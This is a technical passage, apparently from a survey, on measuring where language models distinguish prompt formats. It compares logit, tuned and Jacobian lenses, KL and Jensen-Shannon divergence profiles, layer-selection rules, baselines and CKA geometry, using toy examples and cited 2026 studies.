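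When comparing chat and plain formats, it matters whether a lens trained on ordinary text still works on chats. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, which is LLaMA 13B fine-tuned for chat. On a set of conversations with an assistant, the two lenses matched Vicuna's final predictions about equally well. This is encouraging, though the test didn't cover the special markers used in later chat templates.

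The drawback of this training objective is that a tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from whatever clues an early vector contains, even if the model hasn't yet computed that output. Labels such as "A:" and "Answer:" may come before different kinds of text in the training data. A tuned lens could use this difference to predict different outputs for the two formats before the model has done anything with the labels.

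### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it from the effects of small changes to the stream instead of training it to predict the output. A Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the outputs are the numbers in the final stream at position $t'$, which is either the same position or a later one. The lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

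$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^L_{t'}}{\partial h^\ell_t}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}_\ell(h^\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h^\ell)\right).$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding, arranged so that the product gives one score per token. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula is the logit lens.

In the toy case, the second layer adds four times the second number to the first, so the Jacobian is

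$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The J-lens turns the two vectors after layer 1, (1.75, 0.5) and (1.75, −0.25), into (3.75, 0.5) and (0.75, −0.25). It therefore shows the difference of 3 in the first coordinate one layer earlier than the logit lens does. The J-lens is exact here because layer 2 applies the same linear rule to every prompt. Real layers don't apply a single linear rule to all prompts, and an average over many contexts can describe any one of them poorly.

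The main evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Gurnee and colleagues tested on six sets of prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying Mars before giving its colour. The J-lens ranked the intermediate concept higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens skipped the intermediate step and already gave "red" 38% of the way through the model. On prompts of this kind, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

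The J-lens was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token predictions, and through most of the network it did worse than the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues don't count this as a defect, because they designed it to find concepts the model might express now or later. A difference between two formats' J-lens readings may therefore reflect what the model is likely to say several words later, even if the formats agree on the next token.

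*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the averaging favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, stay steady from one token to the next and are consistent across contexts. Suppose increasing the stream along some direction raises the margin for "9.8" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the J-lens does not detect the direction. This could be a serious gap when studying formats, because a format may work by changing how later layers use a piece of information.

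Tests outside Anthropic have had mixed results. In a replication on GPT-2 small, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it ranked that token higher at only one of 23 layers, and only by one place.

The J-lens's worse result on next-token prediction is limited evidence against it, because it also did worse on that measure in Anthropic's own tests, and the logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2. Its worse predictions of tokens up to five positions ahead are a more serious problem, because averaging over later positions should help with those. The replication did not test intermediate concepts. Another replication, on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B, reproduced several of Anthropic's experiments with a lens fitted on only 25 passages. Both replications could be right, since they measured different abilities on very different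 models.

Other uses of the lens suggest that how well it works depends on the model and the task. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) fed images to language models and read the vectors at patches showing a dog or a cat. In a model with 743 billion parameters, the J-lens separated the two animals from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50. In three Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens worked better than the J-lens in late layers.

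In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) looked for hidden behaviours in altered copies of Qwen3.5-4B. When they decoded differences between the activations of the original and altered models, the J-lens made the relevant words easier to find for some behaviours but not for others. A refined version, the J++-lens, improved the decoding of weight differences in all 12 settings, but its results were still mixed for activations, which are what a comparison of prompt formats uses.

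### Comparing two formats through the same lens

A common defence of lens readings is that both prompts go through the same lens, so its bias cancels, as Liu (2026) argues in *In-Context Fixation*. This is true for one kind of bias and one kind of measurement. Suppose a lens adds a fixed amount to the logit of one answer. Both formats' margins rise by that amount, so the difference between the margins stays the same. But the KL divergence between the two distributions changes, as an example with only two possible answers shows:

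| Bias toward the first answer | Margin in A | Margin in B | Difference | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.46 |

With a bias of 5, both formats give the first answer nearly all the probability, so their distributions are almost identical. If the three rows were successive layers of one model, the KL divergence would rise more than fortyfold while the difference between the margins stayed at 2. A threshold of 0.1 would pick the last of these layers only because the lens's bias had faded by then. This could happen in practice, since Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens stayed biased until the very end of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

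Errors that depend on the vector don't cancel even in the margins. In the toy case, the logit lens missed the second number after layer 1. The formats differed in exactly that number, so using the same lens for both could not recover the difference.

For any lens, a KL divergence above rounding error does at least prove that the vectors differ, because a lens is a fixed function and always gives identical distributions for identical vectors. But this proof adds little, because Nikolaou and colleagues showed that different prompts almost always lead to different final vectors.

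A divergence of zero doesn't prove that the vectors are the same. Normalisation removes length, so (1, 7) and (2, 14) give the same reading. The unembedding also gives some directions almost no weight. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) calls the 5% of directions with the least influence on the logits "dark space", which would be about 205 of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that even a large change in such directions barely affects the output distribution, although later layers may still use it.

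Normalisation creates an exception. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-2's unembedding maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions to nearly zero, and that certain neurons write almost entirely to those directions. Their output lengthens the stream, so normalisation shrinks all the logits and makes the prediction less certain. Two formats that differ only in how strongly they activate these neurons would have a nonzero KL divergence but the same ranking of answers.

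The J-lens also misses many directions in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, because its vectors for different tokens lie in a small part of the space there. Gurnee and colleagues found that no two of the three lenses agreed in those layers. The size of the divergence between formats there may therefore depend more on the choice of lens than on the model.

Even with a single lens, the layer with the largest difference depends on whether researchers compare the vectors or the readings. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) gave three models pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous word, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about money. The angle between the vectors at the shared word was largest in the middle layers and then shrank, but the KL divergence between their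 logit-lens readings peaked in the final layers. That late peak is partly due to how the pairs were selected, because Scott and colleagues kept only those whose final predictions differed by a KL divergence of more than 0.5. The logit lens may also have missed differences in the middle layers that another lens would have shown.

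## KL divergence between two formats, layer by layer

KL divergence reduces the lens readings of two formats at a layer to one number. Plotting that number against depth gives a layer profile, which researchers use to identify the layer where the formats diverge. "The KL at layer 10" can refer to different quantities in different papers, because the phrase is used for three quantities that can disagree completely.

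### The measure and its missing ceiling

Suppose format A gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and format B gives it $q(v)$. The KL divergence from A to B is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence of distribution A from distribution B is the average log ratio of A's probabilities to B's, weighted by A's probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats and the base-2 logarithm gives it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

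Swapping the formats changes the probabilities that weight the KL divergence, and therefore the result. In the table below, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens under format A, but gives the second token less and less under format B. Divergences are in nats.

| B's probability for the second token | KL from A to B | KL from B to A | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
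| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 0.0001 | 3.91 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The KL from A to B grows without limit as B's probability for one token approaches zero, because A still assigns that token a probability of one half. The KL from B to A levels off at $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

A token that is unlikely in both formats hardly affects KL. KL is large when a token is likely in one format and extremely unlikely in the other, which happens most often when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token. If the tiny probability is rounded down to zero, the KL becomes infinite. Scott and colleagues got infinite values in the last layers of Llama-3.2-3B, so they dropped them and compared ranks instead.

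In GPT-2, their KL divergence between two uses of the same word averaged 2.08 in the early layers, 10.70 in the middle and 16.45 in the late ones. If these are nats, the last figure means that a token the model expects in one sentence is typically about 14 million times less probable in the other, which seems too large for real predictions. They describe the lens as multiplying by the unembedding and don't mention normalising first. Skipping that step could explain the large values, because logits then grow with the length of the vectors. For example, the logits (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) give distributions 0.36 nats apart, but multiplying both by ten raises the divergence to 10.0. Part of the rise with depth may therefore come only from longer vectors.

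The last column of the table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

JSD is the same in both directions. $M$ gives every token at least half the probability that $P$ does, so the ratio $P/M$ can't exceed 2, and JSD can't exceed $\ln 2$ (0.693) in nats, or 1 in bits. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) gives the range as 0 to $\ln 2$, while *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.1 requires 44% more divergence on the first scale than on the second.

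JSD has an upper bound, which is one reason to choose it over KL. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared film recommendations after conversations with and without hints about the user's age, race or gender. The first token of a film title could be likely after one conversation and almost impossible after the other, which can make KL arbitrarily large. In the strongly diverging samples they inspected, 20 tokens out of vocabularies of at least 33,000 accounted for over 90% of the JSD.

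Their results also suggest that the choice of measure has a limited effect on which layers rank highest. When they replaced JSD with a symmetric version of KL or with total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), seven to nine of the top ten layers stayed the same. This overlap supports conclusions about the top ten layers as a group more than claims about any single layer.

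JSD has the opposite weakness to KL, because it changes little once the distributions are far apart. Between the last two rows of the table, KL from A to B more than doubles, while JSD rises only from 0.19 to 0.22. Both measures are unsigned, so they don't show which answer gained. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender raised JSD by only 0.005 more than a paraphrase did, but the margin showed a clear direction. Swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5.

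KL can also make a gradual change look sudden. For a small difference $\delta$ between two final vectors, it is approximately

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} F \delta,$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) describes how strongly the output distribution responds to movement in each direction. Doubling the difference therefore quadruples the KL. If $F$ stayed the same and the difference grew by equal steps from layer to layer, it would reach half its final size halfway through the network, while the KL would be only a quarter of its final value. The plot would bend upward late even though nothing special happened there.

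In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this relation on 25 models by placing the same text in an assistant, user or system message and comparing distances between final-layer vectors with KL divergences between predictions. The ratio of divergences grew as roughly the 1.57th power of the ratio of distances. The 95% interval for the exponent, 1.25 to 2.13, includes the predicted value of 2 but is wide.

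### Three quantities with one name

The running-state KL compares lens readings of the two formats' residual streams after a given layer. Layer profiles usually show this quantity, which reflects everything the streams have accumulated through that layer.

The contribution KL uses only what one layer adds to the residual stream. Direct logit attribution gives the layer's contribution to every token's logit, and a softmax over these contributions alone gives a distribution. Sandoval's value of 2.499 for Layer 6 appears to be a contribution KL, since the paper presents it as a difference in direct contributions, though it gives no formula.

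To measure the altered-output KL, researchers change something at a layer, let the model finish, and compare its final output with that of an unaltered run.

A three-token vocabulary shows how far apart the first two can be. Leaving normalisation aside, suppose a layer adds (2, 0, 0) to the logits in format A and (0, 2, 0) in format B. Softmax turns these contributions into (0.787, 0.107, 0.107) and (0.107, 0.787, 0.107). The third token's term is zero, so the contribution KL is

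$$0.787 \times 2 - 0.107 \times 2 \approx 1.36 \text{ nats}.$$

But suppose earlier layers had brought the running logits to (10, 0, 0) in both formats. After this layer, they are (12, 0, 0) in format A and (10, 2, 0) in format B. The first token's probability is 99.999% in format A and 99.96% in format B. The running-state KL is about 0.0003 nats, roughly 4,000 times smaller than the contribution KL.

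The contribution KL is so much larger because it compares two distributions that the model never produces. The model applies softmax only to the total, not to one layer's share. The contribution KL also depends on how researchers scale that share. Dividing both contributions by 10 would lower it from 1.36 to 0.014. The contribution KL can show that a layer favours different tokens in the two formats, but not whether the difference matters to the prediction.

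The running-state KL can mislead in the other direction, because it can change at a layer that treats both formats identically. Suppose the running logits are (3, 0, 0) in format A and (0, 3, 0) in format B, so the KL between the distributions is 2.59 nats. The next layer adds (0, 0, 10) in both formats. The third token now dominates in both, and the KL drops to 0.003, even though the layer's contribution KL is exactly zero. If a later layer removes the 10 in both formats, the KL returns to 2.59, and a researcher looking for the largest jump would wrongly pick that layer.

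Neither quantity sums over layers to the final KL. If one layer contributes (2, 0, 0) in format A and (0, 2, 0) in format B, and the next contributes the reverse, each has a contribution KL of 1.36, for a total of 2.72. Yet both formats end at (2, 2, 0), so their final distributions are identical. The sum can also be too small. Two layers that each add (1, 0, 0) in A and (0, 1, 0) in B have contribution KLs of 0.36 each, while the final distributions differ by 1.36. Changes in the running-state KL from one layer to the next do sum to the final value, but only because the intermediate values cancel. As the jump back to 2.59 shows, such a change isn't the layer's share of the difference. Dividing a gap into shares requires direct attribution of the margin.

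At the last layer, the running-state KL equals the divergence between the model's outputs, because the logit lens there is the same as the model's final step. Researchers could get this value by running the two prompts normally, but it is a good test of the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks for every prompt that the lens's last-layer distribution matches the model's actual output distribution. A missing or repeated normalisation would cause a mismatch.

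The altered-output KL is the only one of the three that can show that the output depends on something at a layer. But a large value doesn't mean that the formats differ there, because disabling a layer the model always needs would change the output in either format. It also depends on what the researchers altered and on the run they compared with. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, builds a comparison into the measure. The researchers removed a few directions associated with one kind of sycophancy from the stream at a layer, then removed the same number of random directions, and finally set the layer's whole output to zero. Their score is

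$$\frac{D_{\text{removed}} - D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{zeroed}} - D_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $D$ is the KL from the unaltered output. The score peaked at layer 22, four layers after the point where the kinds of sycophancy were most clearly separated in the stream. Its peak value was only 0.063, so even there the chosen directions accounted for about 6% of the effect of zeroing the layer, after allowing for random directions.

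### Choices that decide which layer comes out

Most comparisons use the last token position, where the model makes its prediction. Yan and colleagues chose it because attention has already brought in information from the whole prompt, and because it avoids matching positions in prompts of different lengths. But different formats can lead to different kinds of next token. If a chat reply begins with "The" and a plain one with the numerical answer, the KL will be large even if both replies give the same answer. Dura and colleagues dealt with this by having the model write "The answer is" before its answer in both prompt types, and comparing the predictions right after that phrase.

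One can also compare the formats at the words they share. Li and colleagues did this at every token of the repeated message except the last. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so this method detects only the effect of formatting that comes before the shared words. For Sandoval's decimal question, it could reveal an effect of the "Q:" before the question but not of the "Answer:" or "A:" after it.

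Words that appear in both prompts have to be matched by identity, not position. Adding "Q:" at the start shifts every later word to a higher position, so the fifth token of one prompt may correspond to the seventh of the other. Sandoval's interventions used the positions that existed in both prompts, which pairs different words wherever a label has shifted the text.

The shift itself could also affect the model, because the model encodes position. Li and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.8-27B by giving the template's extra tokens the same position number as the token before them, so all later tokens kept their original numbers. When asked who wrote a message in the assistant role, the model answered "you" with a probability of 0.791, compared with 0.795 without the change. The shift in position therefore explained almost none of that format effect.

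Researchers also choose which tokens to include. Li and colleagues dropped special tokens and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, while Yang and colleagues kept only the answer options. The choice matters most in early layers, where a lens may give the answer options almost no probability. KL over the full vocabulary is exactly the sum of two parts. The first compares the total probability the options get in each format. The second adds the divergence among the options to the divergence among all other tokens, each weighted by that group's total probability in format A. If the options get 1% of the probability in A, a divergence of 1 nat among them adds 0.01 nats to the total.

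Plots of raw probabilities can also hide differences between very small values. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracked the probability of a target word through 28 layers, with and without an instruction not to use it, and found no meaningful difference in layers 0–21 because all the curves were near zero. But probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.0001 both look like zero on such a plot, even though the second is a hundred times the first.

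The direction of KL can change which layer has the largest value. Suppose that at one layer A gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, while B gives them 0.9999 and 0.0001. At the next layer A gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The KL from A to B falls from 3.91 to 1.76, so it is larger at the first layer, but the KL from B to A rises from 0.69 to 1.76, so it is larger at the second. JSD is also larger at the second layer.

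The result also depends on how one averages over questions. If one pair of prompts has a KL of 20 and nine pairs have 0.1, the mean is 2.09, which is far from all ten values. Li and colleagues limited this problem within each text by taking the median over token positions. Averaging the layers where the formats diverge has a similar problem. If half the questions diverge at layer 8 and half at layer 24, the mean is layer 16, where none diverge. Averaging the distributions before computing KL can hide the difference entirely. If format A leads to "yes" on one question and "no" on another, and format B does the reverse, the averaged distributions are identical.

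Finally, researchers need a rule for picking a layer from the profile. This is a made-up example for a six-layer model, in which the third column gives the KL between harmless rewordings within one format:

| Layer | KL between formats | KL between rewordings | Same top token in both formats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | yes |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | yes |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | no |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.50 | yes |
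| 5 | 1.60 | 0.80 | no |
| 6 | 1.30 | 0.20 | no |

With a threshold of 0.1, the chosen layer is 2, although the formats differ barely more there than two rewordings do. The formats' top tokens first differ at layer 3 but match again at layer 4. KL jumps most at layer 4 and is largest at layer 5. The ratio of the formats' KL to the rewordings' KL is highest at layer 6, where it is 6.5. Choosing the layer with the largest KL probably favours late layers in real models, because confident predictions allow a much larger KL than uncertain ones.

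Some studies choose the layer without stating a rule. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) compares prompts that ask for introspection with direct ones. It picks layer 60 from a sample plot of the model's preference between two options, where the divergence "clearly occurs". Replacing the attention pattern at that layer accounted for 23.9% of the shift.

### How large is a large divergence?

A KL of 0.3 is hard to interpret unless we know how much KL varies for other reasons. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured typical values on 10,000 texts. In 50 models, the median KL between logit-lens readings from adjacent layers was 3.0 bits per byte of text, with a standard deviation of 13. By the same measure, fine-tuning typically changed a model by 0.40, compressing it to 8-bit numbers changed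 it by 0.44, and two randomly chosen models differed by 2.2.

At roughly four bytes per token, 3.0 bits per byte is about 8 nats per token. This figure compares two layers on the same text, whereas a format comparison uses two prompts at the same layer, so it can't be used as a threshold for comparing formats. But when readings change this much from one layer to the next, a fixed threshold can't be equally strict at every depth. Kishino and colleagues also warn that the logit lens is noisy in shallow layers, where a rule that picks the first layer to cross the threshold is most likely to find one. It makes more sense to set a separate threshold at each layer, based on prompt pairs that shouldn't differ in any important way.

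Rounding alone can change the top token, so it sets a lower limit on the differences that can be attributed to prompt format. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), TinyLlama-1.1B processed the same 100 maths problems in two 16-bit number formats. At each layer up to 20, the top token was the same in both runs for 93–100% of the prompts. A rule based on the first change of top token could find a divergence layer for any prompt where the top tokens differed, even though both runs used identical prompts.

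Checking many layers increases false alarms. If noise had a 5% chance of crossing the threshold at each of 32 layers, and the layers were independent, it would cross in at least one layer 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the real rate would be lower, but a threshold that is right for one layer is still too lenient for a search through all of them.

The next comparison is with harmless rewordings. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the gender result alone is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. Comparing effects only with the random variation between repeated runs of the same prompt was not a strict enough test. In a second dataset, 14 of 24 effects were larger than this variation, but 12 of those 14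 weren't significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

The rewording should change about as many tokens as the format does. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of paraphrased tokens from 5% to 60%, the proportion of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one task and from 5% to 13% on another. The token counts are hard to match for a short question in a chat template, because the template may add more tokens than the question contains. Researchers can instead use another wrapper of similar length that doesn't change the model's answers. For each question, they can then subtract the KL for the harmless change from the KL for the format change at each layer, and test whether the layer's average difference is above zero.

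As a baseline, Li and colleagues kept the text in a user message and changed one word in the sentence before it, for example from "hospital's" to "school's". In the seven models that could tell which messages were their own, this changed the predictions by a median of 8% as much as moving the text from a user message to an assistant message did. In the twelve models that neither recognised their own messages nor represented them distinctly, the figure was 81%. A nonzero KL between the two roles would have looked like a format effect in both groups, but in the second group it was only slightly larger than the effect of changing an ordinary word.

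Another useful comparison is the KL between different questions in the same format. If it also rises sharply at layer 25, the rise probably reflects the depth where predictions in general become specific, rather than a response to format. Scott and colleagues ran a related control for their ambiguous words, using reordered sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance between vectors was 0.546 for the ambiguous words and 0.223 for the reordered sentences. But they didn't compute KL for the reordered sentences, so their late peak in KL has no such baseline.

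Finally, researchers need pairs of prompts whose answers stay the same. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, took 677 school maths problems and either changed the characters' names or rewrote numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". They defined the first divergence layer as the earliest one where the logit lens gives different top tokens for the two versions. When the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, this layer was 9.1 on average in Mistral-7B, 13.0 in Llama-3-8B and 17.2 in Qwen2.5-7B. But the other problems had a first divergence layer too, on average 11.6, 14.7 and 19.5. (These may include problems where one wrong answer replaced another, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

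The differences are statistically significant but predict failure poorly. Given one problem where the answer went from right to wrong and one where it didn't, picking the one with the earlier divergence layer would be correct 54% to 60.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Han and colleagues also counted how often JSD grew from one layer to the next after the first divergence. This count predicted failure better than the divergence layer did in Mistral (67.9%) and Llama (59.3%), but worse in Qwen (56.0%).

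The size of the JSD separated the two groups more clearly. In Mistral, it was about 1.7 times as large for the failures as for the stable problems at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. A large ratio is expected at the last layer, because that layer gives the model's output and the failures are by definition cases where the output changed. The ratio at layer 4 is better evidence of an early difference, but it is much smaller.

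## What it means for a model to distinguish two formats at a layer

A rule for picking a layer from a profile, such as a threshold or the largest jump, doesn't settle what the profile should measure. Researchers who write that a model distinguishes two formats at layer 10 may mean any of five things:

1. The states differ at all. The residual stream holds different vectors in the two formats.
2. A probe can tell the formats apart. A classifier trained on the vectors from some prompts correctly names the format of new prompts.
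3. The geometry changes substantially. The vectors for a set of tokens or questions have a different arrangement relative to one another.
4. The vocabulary readouts differ. A lens turns the two vectors into clearly different distributions over the next token.
5. The preferred answer differs. The readouts rank different candidate answers first.

The list runs from weakest to strongest. Each condition is closer than the one before it to a difference in the model's answer.

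### One model, five layers

A toy model can meet the five conditions at five different layers. Suppose it has five layers, and researchers run four questions through it in formats A and B. The stream at the last position holds four numbers. The first two describe the question, and their values for the four questions are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The unembedding doesn't use the third number. The fourth is the margin of the right answer over the wrong one.

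In format A, the third number is always 0, and the margin is 0 until layer 4 raises it to 2. Format B differs as follows:

| After layer | State in format B | Condition newly met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third number is 0.01 for the first and last questions, −0.01 for the other two | States differ |
| 2 | Third number is 1 for every question | Probe separates the formats |
| 3 | Second number is also 0 for every question | Geometry changes |
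| 4 | Margin is 1 instead of 2 | Readouts differ |
| 5 | Margin is −1 instead of 2 | Preferred answer differs |

After layer 1, no linear probe can separate the formats, because the small differences cancel and the average vector is the same in both. After layer 2, the third number alone identifies the format, but all four questions have moved by the same amount, so their arrangement is unchanged. Layer 3 changes the arrangement, because questions that differed only in the second number now have identical vectors. After layer 4, the right answer is still the more likely one in both formats. If the two answers are the only possible tokens, its probability is 0.88 in format A and 0.73 in format B. After layer 5, its probability in format B is 0.27.

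The five conditions need not be met in a fixed order. The last four all require the states to differ, and a different preferred answer requires different readouts, but there are few other dependencies among them. For example, if layer 3 did nothing, the answer would still flip at layer 5 even though the arrangement of the questions never changed.

Real models meet the weakest condition at essentially every layer, since different prompts almost never produce identical vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from a single layer's vectors at all positions. On GPT-2 small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts. A prompt's format stays recoverable throughout the network, whether or not the model uses it, so whether a probe finds it depends on the kind of classifier and the amount of training data as well as on the layer.

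### Encoded everywhere, restructured in places

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured probe accuracy and geometric change in the same models and found very different profiles for the two measures. The study ran 100 queries through 17 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, under 20 system prompts and also without one. A system prompt is a block of instructions that comes before the user's message.

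Their measure of geometry was centred kernel alignment (CKA). For one query, let $X$ hold the vectors of its tokens at some layer when there is no system prompt, with one row per token. Let $Y$ hold the vectors of the same tokens with a system prompt. After subtracting the mean of each column,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top} X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top} X\|_F \; \|Y^{\top} Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens have the same arrangement in both conditions, apart from a rotation or a common change of scale, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common. In the toy model, with questions as rows instead of tokens, CKA is exactly 1 after layer 2 and 0.71 after layer 3.

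Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if its CKA, averaged over the queries, fell below 0.95. To measure how much CKA varies by chance, they compared halves of the data under identical prompts. The resulting null distribution had a mean of 0.997 and a standard deviation of 0.003. The paper puts the threshold about 300 standard deviations below the mean, but its own figures give about 16, which is still far enough to rule out sampling noise.

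The share of altered layers depended strongly on the kind of instruction. These are averages over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Category | Example of a system prompt | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor who speaks in iambic pentameter | 50.3% |
| Format | Respond only in bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | A doctor specialising in cardiology | 26.2% |
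| Safety | Prioritise user safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal | You are a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

The minimal prompts are a more useful baseline than the null distribution because they add text without including unusual instructions. Formatting instructions altered about nine times as many layers as the minimal prompts did, though one of the four minimal prompts is an empty string, which probably lowers their average. Prompt length doesn't explain the ranking, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts.

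But the formatting instructions require the reply to use JSON or bullet points, contain exactly three sentences, or open with "ANSWER:". Changing "Q:" to "Question:" in a prompt adds no such requirement, so the 44.5% figure is a poor guide to how many layers a change of wrapping would alter.

The share also varies with the model and the threshold. Over all the prompts, Qwen-2.5-1.5B had one altered layer out of 28, while OLMo-2-7B had 22 out of 32 (69%), the highest share of any model. Among the 14 smaller models, the highest share would have been 55% with a threshold of 0.90 and 82% with 0.99, but the models would have ranked in almost the same order.

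Even with the same measure and model, two rules can pick layers that are far apart. In OLMo-2, the steepest fall in CKA comes in the last 6% of the network's depth, which means one of the final two layers. But if 22 of the 32 layers are below the threshold, the first of them must be layer 11 or earlier. In Mistral-7B, the steepest fall comes in the first 6% of the depth.

The probe's results varied much less from layer to layer. Usama and Chang subtracted the vector without a system prompt from the vector with one, and trained a linear classifier to predict the prompt's category from the difference. Accuracy averaged 97.8% and stayed above 85% at every layer of the 14 smaller models, compared with 21% for guessing. They conclude that models encode the category at every layer but restructure their computation only at some layers. They also conclude that models encode safety instructions, but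 that these instructions don't deeply affect what the models do.

Part of this gap comes from the measures. CKA subtracts the mean, so adding the same vector to every token leaves CKA at exactly 1, as when layer 2 of the toy model moved every question. A probe easily detects such a shift, which can also change the answer. Usama and Chang cite earlier evidence that refusal depends on a single direction in the stream. If a safety prompt moved every token along that direction, the model could refuse many more requests while CKA stayed at 1. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't acting on an instruction.

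The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. The examples came from only 19 system prompts, each combined with 100 queries. Ordinary cross-validation puts examples of all 19 in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the individual prompts. Testing it on system prompts absent from training would give better evidence that the layers encode a category.

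Usama and Chang also tested whether the altered layers affect behaviour. On ten coding questions, they replaced the vectors at the five most altered layers with those from the run without a system prompt, then separately did the same for the five least altered layers. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the vectors at the most altered layers changed the amount of code in the output more than replacing those at the least altered layers. This supports a link between CKA and behaviour, but the comparison doesn't control for how far each replacement moved the vectors, and larger changes tend to have larger effects at any layer.

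"Geometry" can mean different things. In the same study, CKA correlated at 0.99 with Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch left after rotating one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible. CKA correlated at only 0.03 with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between vectors. Two papers could therefore both report where the geometry of two formats diverges but measure almost unrelated quantities.

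A large geometric change may also be unrelated to format. *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on multiple-choice questions in four formats with the same content but different capitalisation, spacing, delimiters and layout. It used CKA to compare each layer with the next, rather than one format with another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors reorganised sharply between layers 16 and 17, and the paper reports that this location didn't depend on the format. In one test on science questions, decoding the answer directly from the vectors was right 47% of the time at layer 16 and 89% at layer 17.

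The answer becomes much easier to read at layer 17 regardless of the prompt format, so a jump there in the KL divergence between two formats wouldn't show that the model distinguishes them at that layer.

### When angles shrink and predictions separate

Geometry and readouts can even move in opposite directions, as they did in the study of ambiguous words by Scott and colleagues. The researchers measured geometry by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. These are the typical distances between two uses of a word with unrelated meanings:

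| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

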